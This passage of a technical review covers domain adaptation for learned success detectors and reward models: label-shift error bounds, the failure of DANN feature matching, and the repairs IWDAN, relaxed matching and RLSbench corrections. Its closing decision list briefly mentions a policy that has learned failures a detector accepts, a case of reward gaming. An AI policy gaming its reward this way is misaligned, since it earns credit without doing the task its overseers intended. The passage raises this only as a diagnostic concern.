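The constant acceptance rate may be an even bigger problem. The mean reward stays at 0.50 while the policy's success rate rises from 5% to 90%, so the reward curve shows no progress. BBSE would estimate a success rate of 50% at every stage. Expectation-maximisation would do no better, because the scores are computed from the matched features and so their whole distribution matches the source. Detecting the change would require fresh labels.

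If the team matches the features once and then freezes the detector, the acceptance rate can still rise. A detector matched at 5% success would have, at best, a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0.47. If those rates stayed fixed, it would accept 95% of episodes at 90% success. The average reward would rise with the policy's success rate, but J (TPR minus FPR) would be only 0.53.

Real training rarely matches features exactly. If the acceptance rates in the two conditions are a_S and a_T, the general form of the bound is

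source error + target error ≥ |p_T − p_S| − |a_T − a_S|

The detector's acceptance rates on source and target episodes can differ by at most 1 − 2e, where e is the error rate of the best possible domain classifier on equal numbers of both. Suppose the success rates are 50% and 90%, and the best domain classifier is right 60% of the time. The success rates differ by 40 percentage points, but the acceptance rates can differ by at most 20, so the detector's error rates on source and target episodes add up to at least 20%.

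The same example also illustrates the problem with DANN's objective. Suppose some features let a detector be perfect in both conditions. It accepts 50% of the source and 90% of the target, so the divergence is at least 0.8. A domain classifier could be right 70% of the time by guessing "target" for every success and "source" for every failure. It can always compute the verdict, because the error bound requires it to be at least as flexible as the label classifier. DANN penalises the encoder for features that let the domain be predicted this way. Matching the features reduces the divergence to zero but raises β to at least 0.4, and β isn't part of the training objective. The source labels can't prevent this increase either, because the encoder can give target successes the features of source failures without causing any source errors.

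### The Jensen–Shannon bound

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved a related bound with a different measure of distance. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between two distributions is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Its square root, d_JS, behaves like an ordinary distance. If the outcomes differ more between the two conditions than the features do, then

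source error + target error ≥ ½ · [ d_JS(outcomes) − d_JS(features) ]²

where each d_JS compares the source with the target. The proof has four steps:

1. The detector computes its verdicts from the features, and no computation can make two distributions easier to tell apart. The distance between source and target verdicts is therefore at most the distance between source and target features.
2. Within each condition, the distance between the true outcomes and the verdicts is at most the square root of the error rate.
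3. The distance from source outcomes to target outcomes can't exceed the length of a detour through the source verdicts and the target verdicts. This gives d_JS(outcomes) ≤ √(source error) + d_JS(features) + √(target error).
4. The sum of the two square roots is at most √(2 · (source error + target error)). Substituting this and rearranging gives the bound.

With success rates of 50% and 90%, d_JS(outcomes) is 0.38. For exactly matched features, this gives a bound of only 0.07, while the simple argument about acceptance rates gives 0.40. Much of the looseness comes from step 4, since step 3 gives a target error of at least 0.15 for a detector with no source error. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not necessarily the tightest.

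They also conclude that when the success rates differ significantly, reducing the feature distance and the source error "will only increase the target error". This doesn't follow from the theorem, because the target error can fall while its lower bound rises, as long as it stays above the bound. For example, matching could reduce the target error from 30% to 20% by removing irrelevant visual differences, even as the bound rose from 0% to 7%.

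In *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020), Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues extended the bound to any number of classes. They also showed that it applies to conditional adversarial networks, in which the domain classifier sees the label classifier's predictions combined with the features, so these networks don't avoid the problem. They call methods that learn matched features and minimise source error "fundamentally flawed" when class shares differ, and propose weighting the source examples before matching.

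### Matching successes with failures

Equal success rates remove the lower bound, but they don't guarantee that matching will work. Zhao and colleagues show this with an example in which each episode is a single number x:

- In the source, x is spread evenly between −1 and 0, and an episode succeeds if x is above −½.
- In the target, x is spread evenly between 1 and 2, and an episode succeeds if x is below 1½.

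Half of the episodes succeed in each condition, and a detector that accepts every x between −½ and 1½ makes no mistakes in either. If the encoder adds 1 to every source value and subtracts 1 from every target value, the features are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both conditions, so they match. But source successes lie in the upper half of this range and target successes in the lower half. Any prediction for a given feature value is therefore right in one condition and wrong in the other. The source and target error rates always add up to 100%, so a detector that is perfect on the source gets every target episode wrong.

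A different encoder, one that replaces each target value x with 2 − x, would have matched the features just as well and also aligned the target successes with the source successes. Both encoders have zero source error and zero feature distance, so DANN's objective has the same value for both. Choosing between them requires target labels or some further assumption.

One such assumption is that the encoder changes smoothly and that each cluster of target episodes overlaps with source episodes of the same class. Wu and colleagues use a version of this assumption to prove a guarantee for a relaxed form of matching. In 2019, they wrote that how to ensure the right match was an open question for all domain-adversarial methods.

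### Experiments with changed class shares

Wu and colleagues tested feature matching on artificial data with two classes, split 50/50 in the source and 90/10 in the target. Each class was a cloud of points that moved between source and target but still overlapped slightly with its old position. A network trained only on the source reached 89.4% accuracy on the target. DANN reached 59.1%, just below the 60% limit for a classifier that has matched features and makes no errors on the source. A version that matched the features by Wasserstein distance, another measure of the difference between distributions, averaged 50.8% and varied greatly between runs.

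When the target was balanced as well, every method that matched features exceeded 99% accuracy. This control makes the result convincing because only the class shares changed. But the data were very simple, and DANN may not match features as closely on real images.

Another experiment used MNIST and USPS, two similar collections of handwritten digits. The source contained all ten digits equally often. For the shifted tests, the target contained only the digits 0 to 4 or only 5 to 9. The table gives the accuracy on the target.

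| Source and target | Digits in target | Source training only | DANN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to USPS | 0–9 | 66.7% | 78.5% |
| MNIST to USPS | 0–4 | 74.3% | 50.0% |
| MNIST to USPS | 5–9 | 59.5% | 28.2% |
| USPS to MNIST | 0–9 | 49.4% | 81.9% |
| USPS to MNIST | 0–4 | 69.4% | 57.6% |
| USPS to MNIST | 5–9 | 30.3% | 37.1% |

Matching helped in both tests without a shift and hurt in three of the four with one. The exception, USPS to MNIST with the digits 5 to 9, has a likely explanation. A perfect source classifier with exactly matched features would assign half of the target images to digits that aren't there, so its accuracy could not exceed 50%. In the three cases where DANN did worse, training on the source alone had already achieved more than 50%. In the exceptional case it had reached only 30.3%, which left room for improvement. (DANN's 57.6% in another row is above the limit, so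 its features can't have matched exactly while the classifier was perfect on the source.)

Matching may be worthwhile for a success detector if the visual gap between conditions causes more errors than the difference in success rates would. For example, if a detector trained in simulation is wrong on 40% of real episodes, and success rates differ by only 5 percentage points between simulation and reality, matching could greatly improve its accuracy.

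Zhao and colleagues tracked DANN's accuracy during training on four pairs of digit datasets drawn from MNIST, USPS and SVHN, which contains photographed house numbers. In all four, target accuracy rose quickly, peaked within ten iterations, and then gradually declined even as source accuracy kept improving. They repeated the test after removing 70% of the images of digits 0 to 4 from the MNIST source, and again in a version built around zeros and ones, with 70% of the source zeros removed. On average over five runs, the larger differences in class proportions made the decline stronger.

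One plausible explanation is that the encoder first removes superficial differences, such as stroke thickness, which improves accuracy. The class shares are then among the few remaining clues to where an image came from, so the encoder begins to blur the classes. But none of these runs used equal class shares, so other problems with long adversarial training could have contributed. Stopping early would avoid some of the damage, but a team without target labels can't tell when accuracy peaks.

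### Matched features in learned rewards

For a success detector, the difference in success rates can be one of the clearest differences between the two sets of episodes. In RoboCat's strawberry lifts, for example, people succeeded 94% of the time and the policy 8%. If a team used the human episodes as the source and the policy's as the target, a domain classifier that knew only whether each lift had succeeded would identify its origin 93% of the time. Training would then push the encoder to hide success. With exactly matched features, a detector that was perfect on the human episodes would be wrong on at least 86% of the policy's. (The RoboCat team did not train its detectors this way.)

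If every source episode succeeds and every target episode fails, success and origin are the same label. Any feature that helps to recognise success then also distinguishes source from target, so fully matching features across the two conditions removes all information about success.

In *Third-Person Imitation Learning*, Stadie, Abbeel and Sutskever (2017) trained a reward classifier to distinguish expert from non-expert behaviour and used gradient reversal to make it work from a different camera angle or with different colours. If all the source episodes had come from an expert and all the target episodes from an untrained policy, one objective would have required features that separated the two sets, while the other would have required features that did not. They therefore also collected non-expert episodes in the expert's environment, to give the classifier enough signal.

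The method learned reasonable policies on three simple simulated tasks, and results were much worse without the domain classifier. But when Stadie and colleagues set λ too high, training destroyed information necessary for computing the reward. Training was also unstable at first because the domain classifier disrupted the reward. On a pendulum-balancing task, changing the camera angle left the features with too little information, and the method failed.

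Okumura, Okada and Taniguchi (2020), in *Domain-Adversarial and -Conditional State Space Model for Imitation Learning*, explain the role of failed episodes more explicitly. In one task, human fingers hold a connector in the expert's images and robot fingers hold it in the policy's. They added unsuccessful episodes from the expert's side so that the domain classifier could not treat success as a sign of the expert's environment. The training loss weights expert and unsuccessful episodes equally, so the expert's side has an effective success rate of about 50%. They report that the resulting policies performed about as well as the expert and more than twice as well as the baselines.

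Adding failures to the source data reduces the largest possible difference in success rates from 100 to 50 percentage points. If the source stays at 50%, the lower bound on the total error is 50% for a policy that always fails, zero for one that succeeds half the time and 45% for one that succeeds 95% of the time. The features would therefore be most reliable in the middle of training. Okumura and colleagues draw the policy's data from episodes stored throughout training, which could reduce the problem late in training because early failures lower the average success rate.

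In a more recent case involving language-model rewards, *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) describes a 2-billion-parameter reward model trained on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. The method, DIAL, adds a loss term that reduces the Wasserstein distance between the features of labelled source responses and unlabelled target responses. The table gives DIAL's average results on target data.

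| Labelled source | Unlabelled target | Without matching | With DIAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| English answers | Korean, Thai and Chinese translations | 62.1% | 66.1% |
| Formal rewrites of internet posts | Original posts | 67.1% | 70.3% |
| 10 safety examples | The full set of safety examples | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| Fragments of student essays | Whole essays | 0.508 (correlation) | 0.556 (correlation) |

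These gains are consistent with the lower bounds. Every pair contains one preferred and one rejected response, so half of the responses are preferred in both source and target, and the lower bound on the total error is zero. The success rate of a policy's own responses can differ between source and target, so the bound may not be zero for them.

The encoder can still match the wrong classes. Wu and Choudhury describe a test in which the model had to find the odd one out in a list of foods. If the source lists contain fruit with one vegetable and the target lists contain vegetables with one fruit, the encoder could match fruit with vegetables, and the reward model could learn the rule "not fruit". Their error bound doesn't cover this problem because it has terms for the source error and the distance between the conditions but none like β. It in effect assumes that responses close to each other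 have the same ranking.

One of Wu and Choudhury's experiments does involve a changing policy, a small language model learning which of 227 questions to answer and which to refuse. Some of the questions only sounded harmful, such as how to kill a Python process. After each of 20 rounds of training, Wu and Choudhury sampled the policy's latest responses and matched the reward model's features to them. The policy improved faster and did better on held-out questions than it did with a fixed reward model, averaged over three runs.

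This is some evidence that repeated matching can help while a success rate changes, but it is hard to interpret. The repeatedly matched reward model also received more training than the fixed one, which could explain part of the gain. The matching may have been too weak to make the features fully agree. Wu and Choudhury report only the policy's true reward, not how accurate the reward model was as more responses became correct.

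None of these three papers measured a detector's accuracy on the target at different success rates. The lower bounds apply to any detector with matched features, and the digit experiments show large accuracy losses, but the papers don't show how much accuracy a success detector loses during real policy training.

A team can measure how much accuracy its own detector loses to matching by training one version with matching and one without, then testing both on the same random sample of labelled target episodes. If the error rates were 40% with matching and 10% without, as in the late column of the table for the three stages, the two versions would make about 20 and 5 mistakes on 50 episodes. If the version without matching is accurate enough, the team can keep it and use the prior correction to adjust its scores to the new success rate.

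## Matching features when success rates differ

Exact matching fails when success rates differ because it makes the detector accept the same share of episodes in both conditions. Researchers have addressed this by weighting the source classes before matching, loosening the match, or matching successes and failures separately.

### Weighting the source classes first

Tachet des Combes and colleagues base their repair on an assumption they call generalised label shift. Ordinary label shift requires successes to have the same records in both conditions, which can't hold if the source is a simulator and the target is a real camera. Generalised label shift requires only the same features:

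P_S(features | success) = P_T(features | success)

P_S(features | failure) = P_T(features | failure)

The assumption allows images of a simulated and a real memory module to differ in every pixel, as long as the encoder gives both similar features once the modules are seated. It doesn't guarantee useful features, since an encoder that gave every episode identical features would satisfy it. But a perfect detector can satisfy it at any pair of success rates, whereas exactly matching the overall feature distributions rules out a perfect detector when the rates differ.

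If the assumption holds, a detector that uses these features has the same TPR and FPR in both conditions. Its error rate in each condition is an average of its error rates on successes and on failures, so it can't exceed the worse of the two:

source error + target error ≤ 2 · max(1 − TPR, FPR)

The limit for the running detector is 20%, whatever the success rates. A detector that misses 30% of successes and makes no mistakes on failures has a limit of 60%, even if it scores 95% on a source where successes are rare.

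A second bound covers features that satisfy the assumption only roughly. For two classes it is

|source error − target error| ≤ 2 · |p_T − p_S| · max(1 − TPR, FPR) + 2Δ

where TPR and FPR come from the source and Δ is the larger of their changes between conditions. If the success rate rises from 50% to 90% and neither of the running detector's error rates changes by more than 5 percentage points, its error on the target is at most 18 points from its error on the source.

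Checking the assumption directly requires target labels. But the assumption implies that the target features have the same distribution as the source features once each source class receives its importance weight, and a network can be trained to satisfy this condition. The weighted source has the target's success rate, so matching it no longer forces any errors.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues call the resulting method IWDAN (importance-weighted domain adversarial network). It adds a loop to DANN:

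1. Set both class weights to 1.
2. Train DANN for one pass through the data, multiplying each source episode's domain loss by the weight of its class. Adjust the label loss so that successes and failures count equally overall.
3. During the pass, record the detector's average predictions for source successes, source failures and the target. These averages give the C and μ used in BBSE.
4. Find the weights w that minimise ‖C · w − μ‖², with no negative weights and with weighted source shares that sum to 1.
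5. Average these weights equally with the previous ones, and return to step 2.

For a success detector, step 4 gives the BBSE estimate from average scores, clipped to between 0 and 1. The loop adds almost no training time.

*On Target Shift in Adversarial Domain Adaptation* (Li, Murias and colleagues, 2019) had already weighted the domain loss by class, but estimated the target's class shares from features. Its method mixes the average success and failure features and finds the success rate that brings the mixture closest to the average target features. It can also combine several labelled sources, such as a simulator and two laboratories, giving more weight to those that resemble the target. *Robust Multi-Source Domain Adaptation under Label Shift* (2025) addresses the case where some sources are contaminated.

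#### Results for IWDAN

Tachet des Combes and colleagues created 100 adaptation tasks from the MNIST and USPS digits by keeping a random fraction of each digit in either the source or the target. IWDAN beat DANN on all 100, by 6.55 percentage points on average. When IWDAN used the true class weights, its average gain over DANN was 8.14 points. The gains were larger when the class shares differed more between source and target.

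They also removed 70% of the source images from the first half of the classes in four standard collections. The table gives accuracy on the target.

| Images | No matching | DANN | IWDAN | IWDAN with true weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 75.7% | 83.2% | 92.5% | 94.5% |
| Computer renderings to photographs (Visda) | 49.0% | 52.9% | 60.2% | 62.1% |
| Office objects (Office-31) | 75.7% | 76.2% | 82.6% | 84.4% |
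| Household objects (Office-Home) | 51.3% | 51.8% | 57.6% | 60.9% |

Almost all of the gain on digits came from weighting the domain loss. Weighting only that loss with the true class weights raised DANN from 83.2% to 94.4%, while weighting only the label loss raised it to 84.5%.

Each figure is a method's best test accuracy during training, averaged over five runs. Reporting the best accuracy probably understates IWDAN's advantage, because DANN's accuracy declines as training continues. It also makes every figure higher than a team should expect if it has no target labels to show when to stop training.

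### Loosening the match

Wu and colleagues remove the requirement that the features have equal distributions. Their relaxed match limits only how much more common a feature value z can be in the target than in the source:

P_T(z) / P_S(z) ≤ 1 + β

Target episodes must still have features that occur in the source, but the proportions can differ. A β of 0 requires exact matching. The smallest β that allows a perfect detector in both conditions is

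β = max( p_T / p_S , (1 − p_T) / (1 − p_S) ) − 1

If the source success rate is 50% and the target rate is 90%, the two ratios are 1.8 and 0.2, so β must be at least 0.8. If the source rate is 10% instead, the ratios are 9 and 0.11, so β must be at least 8. With a balanced source, neither ratio can exceed 2, so a β of 1 is enough for any target success rate.

A large β allows a higher target error because the target may contain many more of the episodes on which the detector errs. Even when each feature value means the same thing in both conditions, the target error can be up to 1 + β times the source error. A source error of 5% could become 10% with a β of 1 and 45% with a β of 8. Balancing the source first is therefore better than compensating with a large β.

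#### Training with a relaxed match

One version of the method caps the probability that the domain classifier can assign to "source" at 1/(2 + β). Wherever the density ratio is within the allowed range, the classifier's best output is this cap, so the domain loss doesn't push the encoder to change those features. The loss affects the encoder only where target episodes are too concentrated.

Another version ranks the source episodes in each batch by how strongly the domain classifier scores them as target episodes, keeps the top 1/(1 + β), and matches the target features to theirs. When β is 1, it keeps half. Wu and colleagues say this procedure lacks a theoretical justification for small batches but worked well in practice.

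They tested five versions on the synthetic data with success rates of 50% and 90%. Training on the source alone reached 89.4%, while DANN reached 59.1%.

| Version | β = 0.5 | β = 2 | β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited domain classifier | 66.0% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Sorted source, domain classifier | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Relaxed Wasserstein distance, softplus output | 45.7% | 66.4% | 99.9% |
| Relaxed Wasserstein distance, ReLU output | 97.6% | 99.7% | 99.5% |
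| Sorted source, Wasserstein distance | 79.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

Most versions recovered completely once β exceeded the required 0.8, but the softplus version still averaged 66.4% at a β of 2, with a spread of 41 points between runs. At a β of 0.5, the constraint would let a detector that is perfect on the source accept at most 75% of the target, which limits its accuracy to 85%. Two versions scored far above 85%, so their features can't have satisfied the constraint.

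The improvement was less reliable on real digits. Wu and colleagues tried the first two versions with β at 1, 2 and 4 on four tasks in which half of the digits were missing from the target. Of the 24 combinations, 22 beat DANN but only 18 beat training on the source alone, and no single β was consistently best. When the class shares were equal, loosening the match could lose much of the benefit of matching. On USPS to MNIST, DANN reached 81.9%, but the limited domain classifier with a β of 4 reached 58.5%.

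### Matching within predicted classes

Matching successes with successes and failures with failures would avoid the problem, but the target episodes have no labels. Conditional adversarial networks use the detector's predictions instead. In CDANN, the conditional version of DANN, the domain classifier takes s · h and (1 − s) · h as input for an episode with score s and features h. When predictions are confident, it therefore compares predicted successes across domains separately from predicted failures.

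This isn't enough on its own, because the lower bound on the total error still applies when success rates differ. *RLSbench* therefore combines matching with two corrections:

1. Resample the source so that successes and failures are equally common.
2. Before each pass, predict the label of every target episode and resample the target so that the two predicted classes are equally common.
3. Run one pass of DANN, CDANN or another adaptation method on the resampled data, then repeat step 2.
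4. After training, estimate the real target success rate and apply the prior correction to the scores.

Balancing by predicted labels is only approximate, because errors concentrate in the rarer predicted class. For the running detector, the effect at the three stages of policy training would be:

| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 5% | 30% | 90% |
| True success rate after balancing by verdict | 16% | 42% | 74% |
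| Gap to a balanced source, before | 45 points | 20 points | 40 points |
| Gap to a balanced source, after | 34 points | 8 points | 24 points |

Late in training, half of the episodes that the detector rejects are real successes, so oversampling rejected episodes also adds many successes. The first pass therefore removes less than half of the gap. Later passes do better if matching has made the detector more accurate. Weights from BBSE would remove the whole gap in one pass if TPR and FPR were the same in both conditions.

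### Benchmark results

*RLSbench* is the largest comparison of these methods, covering 13 methods, 14 datasets, 560 source-target pairs and more than 30,000 trained models. It varied the target's class shares across five levels of severity and used no target labels to choose settings. Under the most severe shifts, popular adaptation methods usually did worse than training on the source alone. The two corrections often improved these methods' accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points under large shifts and changed it by less than 0.5 points when there was no shift.

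IWDAN did much worse in *RLSbench* than in the original experiments. Average accuracy across the 11 image datasets and all severities was 70.8% for IWDAN, 70.9% for DANN, 71.8% for DANN with both corrections, and 68.9% for training on the source alone. *RLSbench* suggests that class weights may have little effect on large networks after many passes through the training data, as Byrd and Lipton found, whereas resampling changes which examples the network sees. *RLSbench* also used source accuracy to choose when to stop training, which could explain part of the difference.

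The benchmark's two-class tasks are the most similar to success detection. The table shows average accuracy over all severities.

| Task | No matching | No matching, prior correction | DANN | DANN, both corrections | CDANN, both corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours in images from other hospitals | 77.0% | 77.9% | 86.7% | 88.8% | 88.5% |
| Toxic online comments | 86.8% | 89.1% | 86.6% | 88.8% | 88.9% |
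| Income from census data | 77.4% | 80.0% | 77.2% | 79.4% | 80.4% |
| Hospital readmission | 57.6% | 59.0% | 56.4% | 59.2% | 59.9% |

Matching features improved accuracy by about 11 points on the tumour images, which differ visibly between hospitals. On the other three tasks, the prior correction alone came within a point of the best matched version. The comments are the benchmark's only text data, so this is weak but relevant evidence that a judge of language-model answers may need only the prior correction.

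Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale features using averages and standard deviations from the training data. On the tumour images, recalculating these statistics on the target, together with both corrections, gave 89.3%. This was slightly better than matching and needed less computation. Across all the image datasets, FixMatch did best, averaging 74.1% with both corrections. It trains a network on its own confident predictions for distorted copies of target images.

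Matching can also hurt performance, even with corrections. On satellite photographs taken in different years, training on the source alone scored 69.0%, DANN scored 60.1%, and DANN with both corrections scored 54.5%.

A newer benchmark, *Source-Free Domain Adaptation for Multi-Label Image Classification* (2026), tests ways to adapt a trained model when the source data is no longer available. Each image can contain several objects, so the model makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each kind. Half of the methods extended to this setting did no better than leaving the model unchanged. The paper suggests that the missing class shares may be harder to replace than the labels. One part of its training objective requires assuming that every kind of object appears in half of the images, which is wrong for nearly every class.

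### Errors that the repairs can't detect

IWDAN takes its class weights from a detector that may be wrong in the new conditions. Suppose a detector has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.10 in simulation, but on a real robot its TPR falls to 0.60 while its FPR stays the same. If the policy succeeds 90% of the time, the detector accepts 55% of its episodes. Correcting for the simulated error rates gives an estimated success rate of 56%. If the encoder then matches the features exactly at that rate and the detector becomes perfect on the source, it will accept 56% of the target episodes, and the estimate will stay at 56%. The detector will then be wrong on at least 34% of the target episodes.

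Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove in general that if a classifier is perfectly accurate on the source data and the weighted source features exactly match the target features, the weights stay as they are, whether or not they are correct. In their digit experiments, the weights improved steadily but never became exact. In one test, the estimated weight for the digit 7 was 0.55 instead of 0.70, and the network recognised only 82% of sevens, mistaking most of the others for nines. The researchers say they do not fully understand how the weights change during training.

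Correct weights don't prevent the encoder from matching successes with failures, but they limit the damage. A detector that is perfect on the source will accept the right share p of the target, so every wrongly accepted failure must be balanced by a wrongly rejected success. The error rate can't exceed

2 · min(p, 1 − p)

which is 20% at a success rate of 90% but 100% at 50%. With estimated weights this protection disappears. If the encoder swaps the two classes completely at a true success rate of 90%, the detector accepts 10% of the target, and the loop estimates a success rate of 10%. The weighted features match perfectly, but every target verdict is wrong.

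Relaxed matching can swap the classes too. Wu and colleagues therefore derive an error bound that requires a connection between source and target:

target error ≤ (1 + β) · source error + 3δ₁ + 2(1 + β)δ₂ + δ₃

Here δ₁ is the share of target episodes whose features violate the relaxed match, and δ₂ is the share of source episodes outside two clearly separated groups, one for each class. δ₃ is the share of target episodes that no chain of similar episodes connects to a source episode of the same class. A smooth encoder can't send neighbouring episodes to opposite groups, so such chains prevent the classes from being swapped. If simulated and real images have nothing in common, no chains connect them, so δ₃ can be 1 and the bound then gives no guarantee.

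#### A policy that keeps improving

IWDAN averages each new estimate with the old weights, so the weights lag behind a rising success rate even when the estimates are perfect. If the success rate rises by 5 percentage points between updates, the weights will correspond to a rate about 10 points too low. Matching features exactly with those weights would cause errors on at least 10% of the target data.

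Freezing the encoder after a successful match avoids this problem, because BBSE can then estimate the success rate as it changes, without further matching. The team needs to match features again only if the episodes within a class change, for example because the policy fails in a new way. Relaxed matching with a balanced source and a β of 1 also avoids the need to update β as the policy improves.

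### Choosing between the prior correction, matching and new labels

A small audit of the target episodes to measure their success rate is the best starting point. Weights calculated from that rate can replace the estimated weights in IWDAN, whose accuracy improved by 2 to 3 points on all four image collections when it used the true weights. With 100 labels and a success rate of 90%, the measured rate has a standard error of 3 points.

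The choice then depends on what the labels show:

1. If TPR and FPR are close to their source values, keep the detector and apply the prior correction. The difference in success rates is the only problem, and matching could make the detector worse.
2. If the error rates are much worse but J is still clearly positive, try matching with weights from the labelled sample or with resampled classes. This is most promising when the conditions differ mainly in appearance, as the hospital images did.
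3. If J is close to zero, or the policy has learned failures that the detector accepts, collect more labels and retrain. Predicted labels are then too unreliable for matching within classes.

New labels are also needed when the source data lacks one of the classes. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Binary Classification with an Unobservable Source Subpopulation* (2025) describes a partial exception, where one class is missing from only one of two settings. For a success detector, this could mean having labelled successes and failures on one robot but only failures on another. The paper shows that correct predictions are still possible, but they depend on accurate estimates of how common each combination of setting and class is in the target data.

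Before replacing the detector in the second case, the team should compare the matched version with a detector retrained on the source labels plus some of the new labels. *RLSbench* didn't let any method train on target labels, so its results don't show whether matching beats retraining with a hundred of them. The comparison needs labelled target episodes that neither version has used. A hundred episodes are usually enough to detect a difference of ten percentage points in accuracy, but not a difference of two points.
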